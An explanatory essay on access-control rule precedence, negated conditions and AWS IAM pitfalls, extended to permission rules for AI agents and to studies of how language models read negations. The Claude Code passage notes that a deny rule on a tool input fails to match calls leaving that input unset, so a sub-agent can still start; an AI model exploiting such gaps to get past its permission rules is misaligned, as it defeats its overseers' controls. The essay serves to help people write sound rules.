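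The Kent task reverses the goal. An instructor has demoted Kent from teaching assistant to student, so he should lose access to the attendance and grade files. Kent has his own allow rules for these files, and the student group has a ban on them. Once the participant moves Kent into the student group, the Windows procedure applies the ban and he loses access. Under specific-first, his personal allow rules override the ban because they are narrower, so he can still read and change the grades until the participant removes those rules. With specific-first, 50% of people completed the task correctly, compared with 88% using the Windows procedure in the grid.

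The table shows all six tasks, with the outcome each procedure gives before the participant writes any new rules:

| Task | Intended | Specific-first gives | Windows gives | Correct with specific-first, grid | Correct with Windows procedure, grid | Correct with Windows dialog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jana | allow | deny | deny | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo | allow | deny | deny | 72% | 22% | 39% |
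| Charles | allow | allow | deny | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Kent | deny | allow | deny | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Lance | deny | deny | allow | 94% | 39% | 0% |
| Adria | allow | deny | allow | 61% | 83% | 39% |

The Pablo task has the same structure as Jana's. Charles, a graduate, joins the alumni group but should keep his own permission to read some song lyrics, despite the group's ban.

In one task, Lance is leaving and should lose access to an administrative folder. A rule denies him access to the folder, but a group he still belongs to has permission to read the gradebook inside it. Windows gives precedence to the rule on the single file, so he can still read the gradebook. Nobody using the Windows dialog got this task right. The Adria task has the same kind of conflict with the opposite goal.

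Participants could still fail from the right starting point. Under specific-first, the Charles task was complete as soon as they added Charles to the alumni group, yet 44% failed it.

### Why no procedure wins every task

Reeder and colleagues designed the Charles and Kent tasks as a pair to show that no procedure can suit every author. Both tasks combine a person's permission with a ban on the person's group. If one author wants the permission to hold and another wants the ban to override it, a procedure can match only one of them, because it gives the same outcome whenever the rules and the action are the same.

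So they judge a procedure mainly by what happens when its first answer is wrong. The rule's author has to notice the mistake and be able to fix it. Specific-first makes the fix easy, since a rule for one person and one file overrides anything broader. The Adria task supports this. The Windows procedure gave the right outcome unaided and specific-first didn't, but accuracy did not differ statistically significantly, probably because people could see the red square and click it.

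Averaging the tasks done in the grid gives a rough measure of how much this matters:

| Procedure | Correct when it starts with the intended outcome | Correct when it starts with the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Specific-first | 75% | 68% |
| Windows | 86% | 20% |

If a procedure starts with the intended outcome in a share q of conflicts, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = q·k + (1 − q)·c,

where k and c are the figures in the two columns. On these numbers, the Windows procedure would match specific-first only if it started with the intended outcome in about 73% to 84% of conflicts, with the exact figure depending on how often specific-first did so. In the experiment it did so in two tasks out of six, because Reeder and colleagues had balanced the set. They acknowledge that they don't know how often each kind of task comes up in practice. An organisation whose group bans nearly always apply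 to everybody could be better off with the Windows procedure.

This calculation also gives every mistake the same weight. A student who can't open his homework and a former teaching assistant who can change grades each count as one error.

### Showing the author what the rules do

Maxion and Reeder's *Improving User-Interface Dependability through Mitigation of Human Error* (2005) had already found that people have difficulty detecting and resolving conflicts between rules. The grid addresses the difficulty of detecting conflicts by showing each effective permission directly. The group first tested it on 36 people. In one of the 18 comparisons, everybody succeeded with the grid and 6% succeeded with the Windows dialog, according to Bauer's figures. People did better with the dialog in 3 comparisons. These results can't isolate the effect of the display because the procedure also changed.

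One of the additional tasks in the 2009 experiment is better evidence of the display's effect. The participant had to make sure that nobody in a group called Troublemakers could access anything. The group was already banned from the top folder, but one member, Marie, had permission for a folder two levels down. The Windows dialog shows one person's effective permission for one file or folder at a time, so checking seven people against 29 folders could take 203 lookups. The grid uses a separate colour for the whole group's square when its access is mixed, and the participant can expand the square to find Marie. People were more accurate with the grid under either procedure, so the display helped them find excess permissions.

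The grid helped less with the second difficulty. In the Jana task, people using the Windows procedure did worse in the grid (11%) than in the dialog (44%). With 18 people in each group, this could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that the grid encourages people to click the square they want to change, which doesn't work under the Windows procedure.

In *Formal Definitions for Usable Access Control Rule Sets*, Beckerle and Martucci (2013) describe a similar result from a study of Facebook settings by Egelman and colleagues, in which telling people about their mistakes without guidance on how to fix them led to more incorrect rules. *More than skin deep* (2011), the conference version of the file-server experiment, concludes that a procedure can affect usability in ways "beyond the power of user interfaces to correct".

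An experiment on Linux-style file permissions suggests that changing the interface can still help users considerably. In *Relating Declarative Semantics and Usability in Access Control*, Krishnan (2012) kept the underlying permission system and replaced only the commands for reading and changing permissions. The standard commands show separate entries, and the user has to work out how they combine. In one of his examples, a group's entry lets it read, write and run a file, but another entry, called a mask, limits the group to reading. Krishnan's commands work out the combined result and make the changes needed to carry out the user's request. In a study with 42 participants, he found that the new interface improved how people inspected and edited permissions. Results with the standard commands were much worse when he also required that a change have no side effects and leave no redundant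 entries.

The two conclusions are compatible. In the system Krishnan used, an entry for a named user determines that user's access regardless of what the user's groups can do, so a narrow change can take effect. In Windows, Jana's narrow rule had no effect, and a better display could not have changed that.

### Dropping the deny rules

A policy with only allow rules needs no precedence rule. Smetters and Good (2009) studied more than ten years of access control use in a company's document-sharing systems. People rarely needed to change their policies, but the policies they wrote were quite complex. Smetters and Good suspected that simpler patterns could replace much of this complexity.

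They recommended, among other things, allowing only positive grants of access. According to *Simplify Access Control Models*, a design guideline that quotes them, they argued that without deny rules an author can judge each rule by itself. With deny rules, access depends on the combination of rules and the order in which the system applies them. They also argued that authors could get the same results by defining groups more carefully, since people seemed fairly comfortable creating groups. Email and traditional Unix permissions work without deny rules.

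Professional administrators dislike conflicts too. Beckerle and Martucci interviewed seven IT support staff from four organisations, who said conflicting rules were the most annoying problem in maintaining a rule set. One of them, at an organisation with about 1,000 employees, estimated that meetings about rule changes took a full working day every month.

Deleting every deny rule from the file-server tasks would give access in all six, because each task has a matching allow rule. That is the intended result for Jana, Pablo, Charles and Adria, but it would also wrongly let Kent change the grades and Lance read the gradebook. An author who had planned for a system without deny rules would probably have arranged the groups differently, and might never have given Kent personal permissions. But someone would still have to remember to remove old permissions when a person's role changed.

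### What people forget to put in the grid

People tend to overlook role changes. In *Escape From the Matrix* (2009), Fisler and Krishnamurthi, who had earlier worked on Margrave, interviewed 12 computer science professors about who should see what in their department's faculty-hiring software. The researchers wanted to learn how people describe a policy before anyone turns it into rules.

Only four of the professors mentioned that people's roles could overlap or change. A graduate student might apply for a job and be able to read about the other applicants. An applicant might join the faculty and find the confidential letters about their own application. A grid of current permissions could be entirely correct and still lead to both leaks.

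Many tools ask authors to fill in a grid of roles and information, and Fisler and Krishnamurthi warn that this has "numerous limitations, and even perils". Nine of the 12 professors stated at least some rules by comparison, such as giving technical staff the same access as graduate students. A grid records the resulting permissions but not the reason for them, so nobody can tell from it when the comparison stops being true. Half the professors also gave rules of the form "whatever access this person needs to do the job", so someone else would have to work out which permissions to enter in the grid.

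These warnings are compatible with Reeder and colleagues' results for their Expandable Grid. Participants in that study had a clear goal and used the grid to check whether the rules met it, while the professors were still deciding what they wanted. Fisler and Krishnamurthi judged that the professors' initial rules would have produced a dozen incomplete policies that contradicted themselves and each other. No precedence procedure can match an inconsistent intention. The interviews covered only people with technical training in one department, so other groups may overlook different things.

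### From files to agents

The participants on the music server were novices who finished each task within minutes. Reeder and colleagues note that they couldn't reproduce the harder situation in which an author returns to a rule after weeks or months and has to remember what it was for. People who maintain an agent's rules often face that situation, but they may also know the agent's precedence procedure well, which would help them more than any display.

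The files were also easier to show in a grid than an agent's actions would be. A server has a list of files, and one folder is either inside another or separate from it. An agent with a shell can write an unlimited number of commands, so no grid can have a row for each. A grid could still show every tool an agent has, or the results for a sample of commands, but it might leave out the command that matters.

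A less obvious difference is that the experiment compared the two procedures only where the rules named different people or groups. If two rules name the same person and one covers a folder while the other covers a file inside it, both procedures follow the rule for the file. For an agent, the closest equivalent of this folder-and-file conflict is a ban on `aws *` with an exception for `aws s3 ls`, and the experiment didn't compare ways of resolving it.

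The results transfer more directly to an organisation with several agents. Suppose a company bans all its customer-facing agents from the payments system but has given its billing agent individual permission to make payments. If it then moves the billing agent into the customer-facing group, the agent can still make payments under specific-first, as Kent could still change grades. Deny-first removes the access at once. If the company instead wants one customer-facing agent to issue refunds, it is in Jana's position, and specific-first makes the exception easy.

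Windows is only partly a deny-first system, since it let Lance read the gradebook. Claude Code's procedure, in which any matching ban wins, would refuse access in all six file-server tasks. That is the intended outcome for Kent and Lance but over-refusal in the other four. None of the tasks would have started with over-permission, whereas Kent's did under specific-first and Lance's did under Windows.

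The tasks fit the security case for deny-first, which draws on Saltzer and Schroeder's point that people discover wrong refusals sooner than unwanted access. Jana and Pablo both reported their problem, but Kent would have had no reason to report that he could still change grades.

Reeder and colleagues accept that specific-first carries this risk. They reply that the grid makes unwanted exceptions easier to spot, and that authors who can't express the policy they want may settle for one that is too permissive. The first reply is weaker than it sounds, since the participants who failed the Kent task could see the grid. The second is stronger, because a deny-first author who wants to give Jana access may delete the ban on her whole group. Refusing Jana alone was harmless, but deleting the ban gives everyone in the group access.

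The experiment also had no equivalent of "ask". Yan tested a permission system for agents with all three effects on 113 people from outside the software industry. The underlying software applies the strictest matching rule, but Yan's experiment assigned each action to one category at most, so no rules conflicted and the results can't show which procedure is better for agents. The 35 participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When those rules produced a prompt about an action beyond the assigned task, participants approved it 133 times out of 199.

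If other authors write rules this way, many conflicts in agents will be between "allow" and "ask". Giving "ask" precedence is the cautious choice, but it only postpones the decision, and Yan's participants usually said yes. Only a ban stops the action regardless of that decision. This favours deny-first for agents, provided an author can make an exception without deleting the ban.

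## Exceptions and conditions that contain a negation

An author can write an exception in two ways. Suppose employees may use a company's human resources portal unless they are on leave. The author could put a "not" in the condition of a single rule:

- allow if the user is an employee and is not on leave

Or they could add a second rule that refuses:

- allow if the user is an employee
- deny if the user is on leave

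*On the Expressive Power of Negated Conditions and Negative Authorizations* (Iyer, Masoumzadeh and Narendran, 2022) uses this example to distinguish two kinds of negation. A negated condition changes which requests a rule matches, while a negative authorization, the paper's term for a deny rule, changes what happens to the requests it matches. If the software refuses by default and deny rules take precedence, both versions of the portal policy give the same results. Many policy languages also allow both kinds of negation in one rule, as in "deny if the user is not an employee".

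### What deny rules cannot express

Iyer and colleagues compared two simplified policy languages. One has only allow rules, but their conditions can contain "not". The other has allow and deny rules but no "not". They proved that the first language can express every policy the second can, and some that the second cannot.

Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, in *Towards a Theory for Semantics and Expressiveness Analysis*, give a realistic case. Students can open the coursework for any course they are taking. Students who took the course before can open it too, unless it is restricted to current students. With "not", this takes two rules:

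- allow if the student is taking the course
- allow if the student took the course before and the coursework is not restricted

Without "not", the author would have to allow former students and then deny them restricted coursework. But someone repeating the course is both a former and a current student, so the deny rule blocks them as well. Another allow rule won't help if deny rules take precedence.

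No other set of rules without "not" works either, as these three requests from former students show:

| Coursework is restricted | Student is taking the course now | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | allow |
| yes | no | deny |
| yes | yes | allow |

In each successive row, one more condition is true. A rule without "not" keeps matching as more conditions become true, so the allow rule that matches the first row also matches the second. The policy's author needs a deny rule to override it in the second row, but that rule also matches the third. Iyer and colleagues use the same steps in their proof, with an abstract policy that allows a request if an odd number of its three conditions hold.

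Masoumzadeh and colleagues prove that an ordered list of allow and deny rules can express any policy without "not", if the first matching rule applies. The coursework policy becomes "allow if taking the course", "deny if restricted", "allow if taken before", in that order. This spares the policy author from writing a negation, but the rules have to be in the right order.

### The four forms

Let P be a fact about a request, such as "the recipient is a colleague". A rule can allow or deny, and it can apply if P is true or if P is not true. P may also be unknown, for example because the company directory is down. The software then either skips the rule or applies it. The table shows what each rule does if it is the only one:

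| Default | Rule | P true | P false | P unknown, rule skipped | P unknown, rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deny | allow if P | allow | deny | deny | allow |
| deny | allow if not P | deny | allow | deny | allow |
| deny | deny if P | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| deny | deny if not P | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| allow | allow if P | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| allow | allow if not P | allow | allow | allow | allow |
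| allow | deny if P | deny | allow | allow | deny |
| allow | deny if not P | allow | deny | allow | deny |

In half the rows, the rule never changes the outcome because its effect is the same as the default. "Allow if P" and "deny if not P" give the same outcome if the first has a default of deny, the second has a default of allow, and it is known whether P is true. If both have the same default, one of them does nothing by itself, even though the two rules sound the same.

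Micro Focus' *Controlling Access with a Deny Rule and a Negative Condition*, a page from a software manual, describes a rule that restricts an application to managers by denying access to anyone who does not have the Manager role. Managers don't match this rule, so it neither denies nor grants them access. If the software denies access by default and no other rule allows managers, nobody can open the application.

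A companion page, Micro Focus' *Using Deny Rules with a General Permit Rule*, describes a policy that ends with a permit rule with no conditions. That rule admits everyone the deny rules did not block, including anyone they should have blocked. Micro Focus warns that most people find deny rules harder to write than permit rules, partly because they have to think about what happens when the condition doesn't match.

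### Lists of what a rule leaves out

AWS calls a rule a statement. A statement names actions, resources such as files, and sometimes principals, which are the users or programs making the request. `NotAction`, `NotResource` and `NotPrincipal` match everything except what the author lists.

In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) describe a musician who wants to publish some files from S3, Amazon's storage service. The first version of the policy has one statement that allows everyone to read everything and another that denies everyone all access, so nobody can read anything. The musician then replaces the deny statement's `Resource` with a `NotResource` that lists two patterns, `mp3s/A1/*.mp3` and `lyrics/A1/*.txt`. The deny statement now covers every file except the songs and lyrics that match those patterns, so everyone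 can read those files and no others.

The deny statement does not publish the files. The general allow statement does that, and the deny statement takes back the rest. The next table shows what each kind of statement would do with the same two patterns, with and without the general allow:

| Statement | Alone: listed files | Alone: other files | With general allow: listed files | With general allow: other files |
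|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow, `Resource` | allow | deny | allow | allow |
| Allow, `NotResource` | deny | allow | allow | allow |
| Deny, `Resource` | deny | deny | deny | allow |
| Deny, `NotResource` | deny | deny | allow | deny |

The musician's policy is in the last row, on the right. If they forgot the "Not", they would publish everything except the songs and lyrics. The first row, on the left, gives the intended result with one statement and no negation. The longer version's one advantage is that its explicit deny also covers permissions added later.

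`NotAction` is riskier with "allow" than with "deny". AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* includes a statement that allows every action in every service except IAM, which manages accounts and permissions. Someone who writes this grants actions they have never heard of, and AWS warns that it may grant more than they intended.

With "deny", `NotAction` grants nothing. AWS's example is a statement whose effect is `Deny`, whose `NotAction` is `iam:*` and whose condition is that `MultiFactorAuthPresent` is `"false"`. It contains three negatives. To read it, start with the condition:

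1. The statement applies to people who signed in without a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.
2. It covers everything they might do outside IAM.
3. It denies those actions.

The ban does not apply to someone who signed in with a second proof, or to someone who wants to use IAM without one. Both still need permission from another statement.

The `NotResource` page in AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* says never to write a statement that allows all actions on everything except one storage container. It calls this "very dangerous" because "all actions" includes changing permissions, so the statement doesn't reliably protect even the excluded container.

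AWS doesn't support `NotPrincipal` with "allow" and recommends against using it in new policies even with "deny". If the author exempts a user but forgets to exempt the user's account, the statement may deny the whole account. The recommended replacement denies everyone and moves the negation into a condition, `ArnNotEquals`, which exempts the user or role whose identifier the author gives. AWS describes its example as a way "to explicitly allow" a role to read some files, although the statement only exempts the role from a ban.

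### When a value is missing

A condition in AWS compares a value in the request, such as a label or a network address, with values in the policy. According to the page on condition operators in AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, if the request doesn't contain that value, an ordinary comparison is false and a negated one is true. Adding `IfExists` to the name of a comparison makes it true when the value is missing.

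| Condition | Value is the one listed | Value is different | Value is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `StringEquals` | true | false | false |
| `StringNotEquals` | false | true | true |
| `StringEqualsIfExists` | true | false | true |
| `StringNotEqualsIfExists` | false | true | true |
| `Null` set to `"true"` | false | false | true |
| `Null` set to `"false"` | true | true | false |

A negated condition that is true when a value is missing can be safe in a rule that denies an action but unsafe in one that allows it. For example, the rule "allow sharing if the label is not 'confidential'" lets an agent share every document that nobody has labelled, while "deny sharing if the label is not 'public'" keeps those documents private.

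The multi-factor example uses `BoolIfExists`. With plain `Bool`, a request that contained no information about how the user signed in would not match, so the ban would not apply to it.

`IfExists` has the opposite effect on an allow statement, making the policy more lenient. AWS gives an example where that is the right choice. An author wants to let people start three types of virtual machine and writes an allow statement that checks the type. But starting a machine also uses other resources, such as a disk image, which have no machine type. The check fails for those resources, so nobody can start a machine. With `StringLikeIfExists`, the statement checks the type only where there is one.

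The `Null` condition tests whether a value is missing, so `"true"` means that the value is absent. AWS's example allows only people with temporary credentials by requiring `Null` to be `"false"` for the credentials' issue time. Anyone who reads `"false"` as "this value must be absent" will get the rule backwards. The correct setting also depends on whether the rule allows or denies requests. To require a value, an author can allow requests where `Null` is `"false"` or deny requests where it is `"true"`.

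Micro Focus lets the author set whether an error in a condition counts as true or false. In its example, a deny rule tests a user attribute called `hatSize`, which some users don't have. If errors count as false, the software skips the deny rule for those users and lets them in under the general permit rule. If errors count as true, it refuses them along with everyone whose hat size matches. For a permit rule the strict value would be false, so an author who copies the setting from a deny rule to a permit rule reverses its effect.

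Claude Code has no such setting. Its deny and ask rules can test an input to a tool, but a rule never matches an input that the model leaves out, even if the rule uses `*` to match any value. For example, someone might deny `Agent(model:*)` to stop the agent from handing work to a second agent. Anthropic explains that this rule doesn't match a call that leaves `model` unset, so the second agent can still start. Denying `Agent`, without brackets, covers every call.

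### "And" and "or" inside a negation

De Morgan's laws describe what happens when a "not" moves inside brackets:

- not (A or B) = (not A) and (not B)
- not (A and B) = (not A) or (not B)

Like "not confidential or external" earlier, "not A or B" has two readings. Moving the "not" inwards without changing "or" to "and" produces a third condition:

| A | B | (not A) or B | not (A or B) | (not A) or (not B) |
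|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | true | true |

All three give the same result only in the last row, so testing the rule on an action that is neither A nor B can't show which one the author wrote.

This mistake is especially easy to make with "unless". "Deny unless A and B" means "deny if not (A and B)", which is the same as "deny if not A or not B". It is easily miswritten as "deny if not A and not B", which refuses only requests that fail both tests.

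AWS's documentation appears to contain this mistake. A VPC endpoint is a private connection between a customer's network and an AWS service. AWS's *Controlling access from VPC endpoints with bucket policies* describes a policy that denies all access unless the request comes through a particular endpoint and from a particular range of addresses. The policy itself is a deny statement with two negated conditions, one for the endpoint and one for the address. AWS's *Conditions with multiple context keys or values* explains that a statement applies only if all its conditions are true.

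| Right endpoint | Right address | What the text describes | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no ban | no ban |
| yes | no | deny | no ban |
| no | yes | deny | no ban |
| no | no | deny | deny |

Someone who copies the policy to require both will get a policy that requires either. AWS's edition for China has the same sentence, also above a deny statement with two negated conditions.

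The fix is to write two deny statements with one condition each. AWS recommends this in its support article *How does IAM evaluation logic work for an explicit Deny policy*. The article's sample policy requires four tags on every new virtual machine and has a separate deny statement for each tag. If all four tests were in one statement, it would not block a machine with just one correct tag. The statements' names could mislead a reader, though, because each begins with "Allow", as in `AllowRunInstancesWithRestrictions1`.

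An extra condition makes an allow rule stricter and a deny rule more lenient. Claude Code's tests of tool inputs avoid this problem because each rule can name only one input. An author who wants to restrict two inputs has to write two rules, and a call that matches either one triggers the restriction.

AWS applies De Morgan's laws within a single list. `StringEquals` with the values `sandbox`, `dev` and `prod` is true if the request has any of them, and `StringNotEquals` with the same list is true only if it has none. A policy author can therefore safely negate a list by changing its operator, but can't negate a pair of conditions by changing both operators.

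### "Any", "all" and empty lists

Some parts of a request have several values, such as the recipients of an email. A condition then has to specify whether it is about all of them or any of them:

| Condition | Only colleagues | Colleagues and outsiders | Only outsiders | Empty list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all are colleagues | true | false | false | **true** |
| any is a colleague | true | true | false | false |
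| all are outsiders | false | false | true | **true** |
| any is an outsider | false | true | true | false |

As with Kubernetes' empty rules, an "all" condition is true for an empty list because no item fails the test, and an "any" condition is false because no item passes it.

Suppose the author writes "allow if all recipients are colleagues", and the agent emails a mailing list whose members the software fails to look up. The list of recipients is empty, so the condition is true and the email goes out. "Deny if any recipient is an outsider" has the same gap, because the condition is false and the ban doesn't apply. The author also needs to require that the list isn't empty.

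AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* gives this advice for its "all" operator, `ForAllValues`. Its example lets people remove two tags, `environment` and `cost-center`, from a virtual machine. The allow statement requires every tag in the request to be one of these two and uses `Null` set to `"false"` to rule out a request with no tags. If the statement used the "any" operator, a request to remove `environment` and `dept` would match, even though `dept` isn't on the list.

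Combining "all" with "not" seems to have confused AWS's own writers. One of their examples denies access to files outside certain parts of a company, using `ForAllValues:StringNotLike`. The page then lists whether three requests match the condition:

| Where the file is | Result by AWS's rules | Result AWS prints |
|---|---|---|
| in a listed part of the company | no match, so no ban | match |
| in an unlisted part | match, so deny | no match |
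| location missing from the request | match, so deny | no match |

All three printed results are the opposite of what the rules on the same page imply. The writer probably checked whether the location matched the list and forgot the "not" in the operator's name. The policy does what its author wanted, but readers who rely on the table will think the operator does the opposite of what it actually does.

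### Keeping or removing a negation

A negation is often the clearest choice when the exceptions are few and the rest of the set keeps growing. AWS's payroll example uses `NotResource` to deny a group of staff access to everything in S3 except the Payroll folder. Without it, the author would have to list every other folder and add each new one. With `NotResource`, as with an allow list, the software denies access to any folder the author forgets to list.

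AWS's support article recommends "deny" with `StringNotLike` to prevent accidental access. This is a double negative, but unlike "allow if P", it is an explicit deny, so later permissions can't override it. Authors can use both forms, with an allow rule to grant access and a "deny if not" rule to limit the access that later permissions can add.

Readers also have little trouble with one "not" attached to a familiar exception. "Employee and not on leave" has the form "p and not q", which 92% of the developers in Baron and Feitelson's experiment understood completely. Replacing "not on leave" with a positive fact, such as "active", would make the rule slightly easier to read, but someone would have to keep that fact up to date. The replacement would also change the result when the value is missing. In AWS, a user with no leave record passes "not on leave" but fails "active".

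Removing deny rules altogether costs more. Iyer and colleagues show how to convert them into allow rules with negated conditions. Suppose the default is allow and a policy denies requests that are "A and B" or "C and D". An equivalent policy with a default of deny needs four rules:

- allow if not A and not C
- allow if not A and not D
- allow if not B and not C
- allow if not B and not D

Each allow rule requires one particular condition from each ban to be false. As a result, k bans with m conditions each can become as many as mᵏ allow rules. For example, ten bans with two conditions each could become 1,024 allow rules.

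The converted policy is also harder to change. If the original policy refuses by default and gives deny rules precedence, an author can add a ban by writing one rule. In the converted policy, the author has to add the negated ban to every existing allow rule, and anyone who later writes a new allow rule has to remember to include it.

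## Prohibitions written in plain language and read by a model

In policy code, brackets and operators determine what each "not" applies to. In English, the reader has to infer this, so an instruction can have two meanings even if the model makes no mistake. An author who intends one meaning may never notice the other.

### How far a "not" reaches

"All tools are not allowed" can mean that the agent may use no tools, or that it may use some tools but not every one. The first reading is "for every tool t, not allowed(t)" and the second is "not (for every tool t, allowed(t))". The second doesn't specify which tools are prohibited, so a model that adopts it has to guess. "Use no tools" and "use only the calendar" avoid this ambiguity.

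In "do not delete or send without approval", the uncertain part is "without approval", which may go with both verbs or only with the second:

| Reading | Deleting | Sending |
|---|---|---|
| Do neither without approval | ask | ask |
| Never delete, and don't send without approval | deny | ask |

If the author intends the second reading and the model adopts the first, the agent will request approval for deletions that nobody should approve. A person who usually says yes, as Yan's participants did, may approve them. Writing "and" instead of "or" adds another reading, in which the agent needs approval only if it does both.

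A prohibition that ends with a reason can also be ambiguous, because the "not" may or may not apply to the reason. "Do not delete files because they are old" may ban deleting the files and give their age as the reason to keep them, which would make sense for an archive. It may instead mean that age alone doesn't justify deletion, so the agent could still delete old files for other reasons.

### Forbidden, permitted and not required

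"The agent must not ask" and "the agent need not ask" look alike, but the first forbids asking and the second makes it optional. Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, makes the difference visible. It writes OA for "A is obligatory", PA for "A is permitted" and ¬ for "not". Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set out how these combine:

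| Term | Wording | In symbols | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | must A | OA | ¬P¬A |
| Permission | may A | PA | ¬O¬A |
| Prohibition | must not A | O¬A | ¬PA |
| No obligation | need not A | ¬OA | P¬A |

In "must not ask before sending", the "not" applies to the asking, so asking is forbidden, whereas in "need not ask before sending" it applies to the duty, so asking is optional. The word order doesn't show this difference, because "not" follows the modal verb in both. Translation adds to the risk of confusion, since the German "muss nicht" looks like "must not" but means "need not".

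"Must not ask", like "don't ask" in Claude Code, leaves open whether the agent may send. An author who wants fewer interruptions is safer writing "send without asking".

The meaning of "or" in a rule depends on the verb before it. An agent that must tell Ana or Ben complies by telling either one. An agent that may email Ana or Ben can normally email whichever it chooses, and one that must not email Ana or Ben can't email either. Ozeki and colleagues point out that standard deontic logic doesn't capture the permission. People readily infer "you may eat an apple" from "you may eat an apple or a banana", but the logic doesn't allow that inference.

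Four of the five 2024 models tested always recognised that "not required" doesn't imply "not allowed", while the smallest got this right 55% of the time. Equivalent wordings of a ban were harder. GPT-4o accepted that "not permitted to" implies "mandatory not to" in 72% of cases, but in only 45% when the sentence contradicted common sense. These models are old, but the test distinguishes confusing a ban with a free choice from failing to recognise the same ban in other words, two mistakes that later studies tend to mix.

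### Disagreeing with "should not"

The most alarming figures about models and negation come from two audits of moral judgement. The first, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The prompt proposed either that he should rob the store or that he should not, and the model had to answer "agree" or "disagree".

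Elkins and Chun counted a model as endorsing the act if it agreed that the person should do it or disagreed that the person should not. By this count, four small open models (ones anyone can download and run) endorsed the act 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". The larger audit in Elkins and Chun's *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) covered 23 models and 39,975 decisions. Its open models endorsed the act 29% of the time under "should" and 80% under "should not".

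This sounds as if forbidding a robbery makes a model favour it. The raw answers behind the first audit's figures suggest something duller:

| Models | Disagreed with "should" | Disagreed with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 76% | 77% |
| US commercial models | 75% | 34% |
| Chinese models | 63% | 21% |

A model that was consistently for or against each act would answer "disagree" to exactly one of the two sentences, so its row would add up to 100%. The small open models answered "disagree" to about three quarters of the proposals, whether or not the proposal contained a "not". The word may have had no effect on their answers, or they may just have tended to answer "disagree".

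The deontic table shows another weakness in the measure. Disagreeing with a prohibition means only that the act is permitted (¬O¬A), so someone who thinks an act is acceptable but not required should disagree with both sentences. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this, though they found only one such view among 198 responses classified by hand.

A bigger problem is that the measure gives the model a double negative. A model that opposes the robbery has to agree with a negative sentence, and one that supports it has to disagree with that sentence. A model could understand "should not rob" and still lose track of the negatives at this last step, as Baron's developers did with `!hasNoFruit`. The answer format made this more likely because the model had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before giving its reasons.

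The hand classification supports this explanation. Of 102 responses that the measure counted as endorsements, 39 were not endorsements, and 25 of those 39 opposed the act. After correcting for this, Elkins and Chun estimate that genuine support across all the models was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not". The sample is small, but it gives no sign that a simple "not" increases support for the forbidden act.

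The answers are still unstable, and not only in small models. In the robbery case, the US commercial models disagreed with "should rob" 60% of the time and with "should not rob" 98% of the time. This is a good reason to distrust a model's one-word verdict on a negated proposal, for example when a company uses a model to judge whether an action breaks a rule. It is weak evidence about agents that receive prohibitions, because an agent told not to delete backups doesn't have to say whether it disagrees with that sentence. Elkins and Chun state that they measured opinions about other people's dilemmas and did not test whether models obey instructions.

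### When the prompt defines "not"

A rule can also be unclear about what makes a "not" true. Suppose a company's rulebook contains two definitions:

- a document is public if it is not internal
- a document is internal if it is not public

Nobody has labelled a certain report, and the agent may share public documents. There are two consistent accounts of the report, one in which it is public and one in which it is internal. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models can follow four established ways of handling such cases:

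- Negation as failure tries to prove a statement and treats it as false if the attempt fails. Here the attempt goes round in circles and never finishes.
- The well-founded reading has a third value, "undefined", for statements caught in such a circle.
- The credulous reading accepts a statement if it is true in at least one consistent account.
- The skeptical reading accepts it only if it is true in every consistent account.

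A circle of three behaves differently because it has no consistent answer. Suppose Sales owns a file if Legal doesn't, Legal owns it if Finance doesn't, and Finance owns it if Sales doesn't. If Sales owns it, Legal doesn't, so Finance does, but Finance can own it only if Sales doesn't. Assuming that Sales doesn't own it also leads to a contradiction.

| Reading | Is the report public? | Does Sales own the file? |
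|---|---|---|
| Negation as failure | never finishes | never finishes |
| Well-founded | undefined | undefined |
| Credulous | yes | no |
| Skeptical | no | yes |

The bottom-right entry is "yes" because there is no account in which the statement is false. An "all" condition is true for an empty list for the same reason.

Bao and colleagues generated 120 larger puzzles of this kind, used logic software to work out the correct answers, and put the puzzles into plain English. When the prompt specified which of the four readings to use, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini got at least 98% right on three readings and 81% on the well-founded one. Three open models scored between 31% and 74%. Reordering the rules changed their answers in more than half of cases, but almost never changed those of the two best models.

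When the prompt didn't specify a reading, the two best models agreed with each other on all 120 puzzles. They gave a definite answer only if at least one consistent account existed and all consistent accounts supported that answer. Otherwise, they replied that the question couldn't be settled. This is a sensible default for a safety rule, provided the agent then checks with a person.

The puzzles are artificial, and the main ones are all roughly the same size. They also don't cover rules that require positive evidence that a document isn't confidential before an agent may share it. Such rules would keep an agent from sharing unlabelled documents. Bao and colleagues leave that kind of negation for future work.

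### Answers that come back

Some models of the same generation do badly on a much simpler task. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a "not", as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models tested repeated their original answers in 37% to 71% of cases, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 52%.

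People rarely ask what isn't the capital of Spain, so a model might reasonably treat the negation as a typing error, much as people read "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" as advice not to ignore any head injury. That could explain some of the repeated answers. But the models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it, which fits a second explanation, that a strong habit sometimes overrides the "not".

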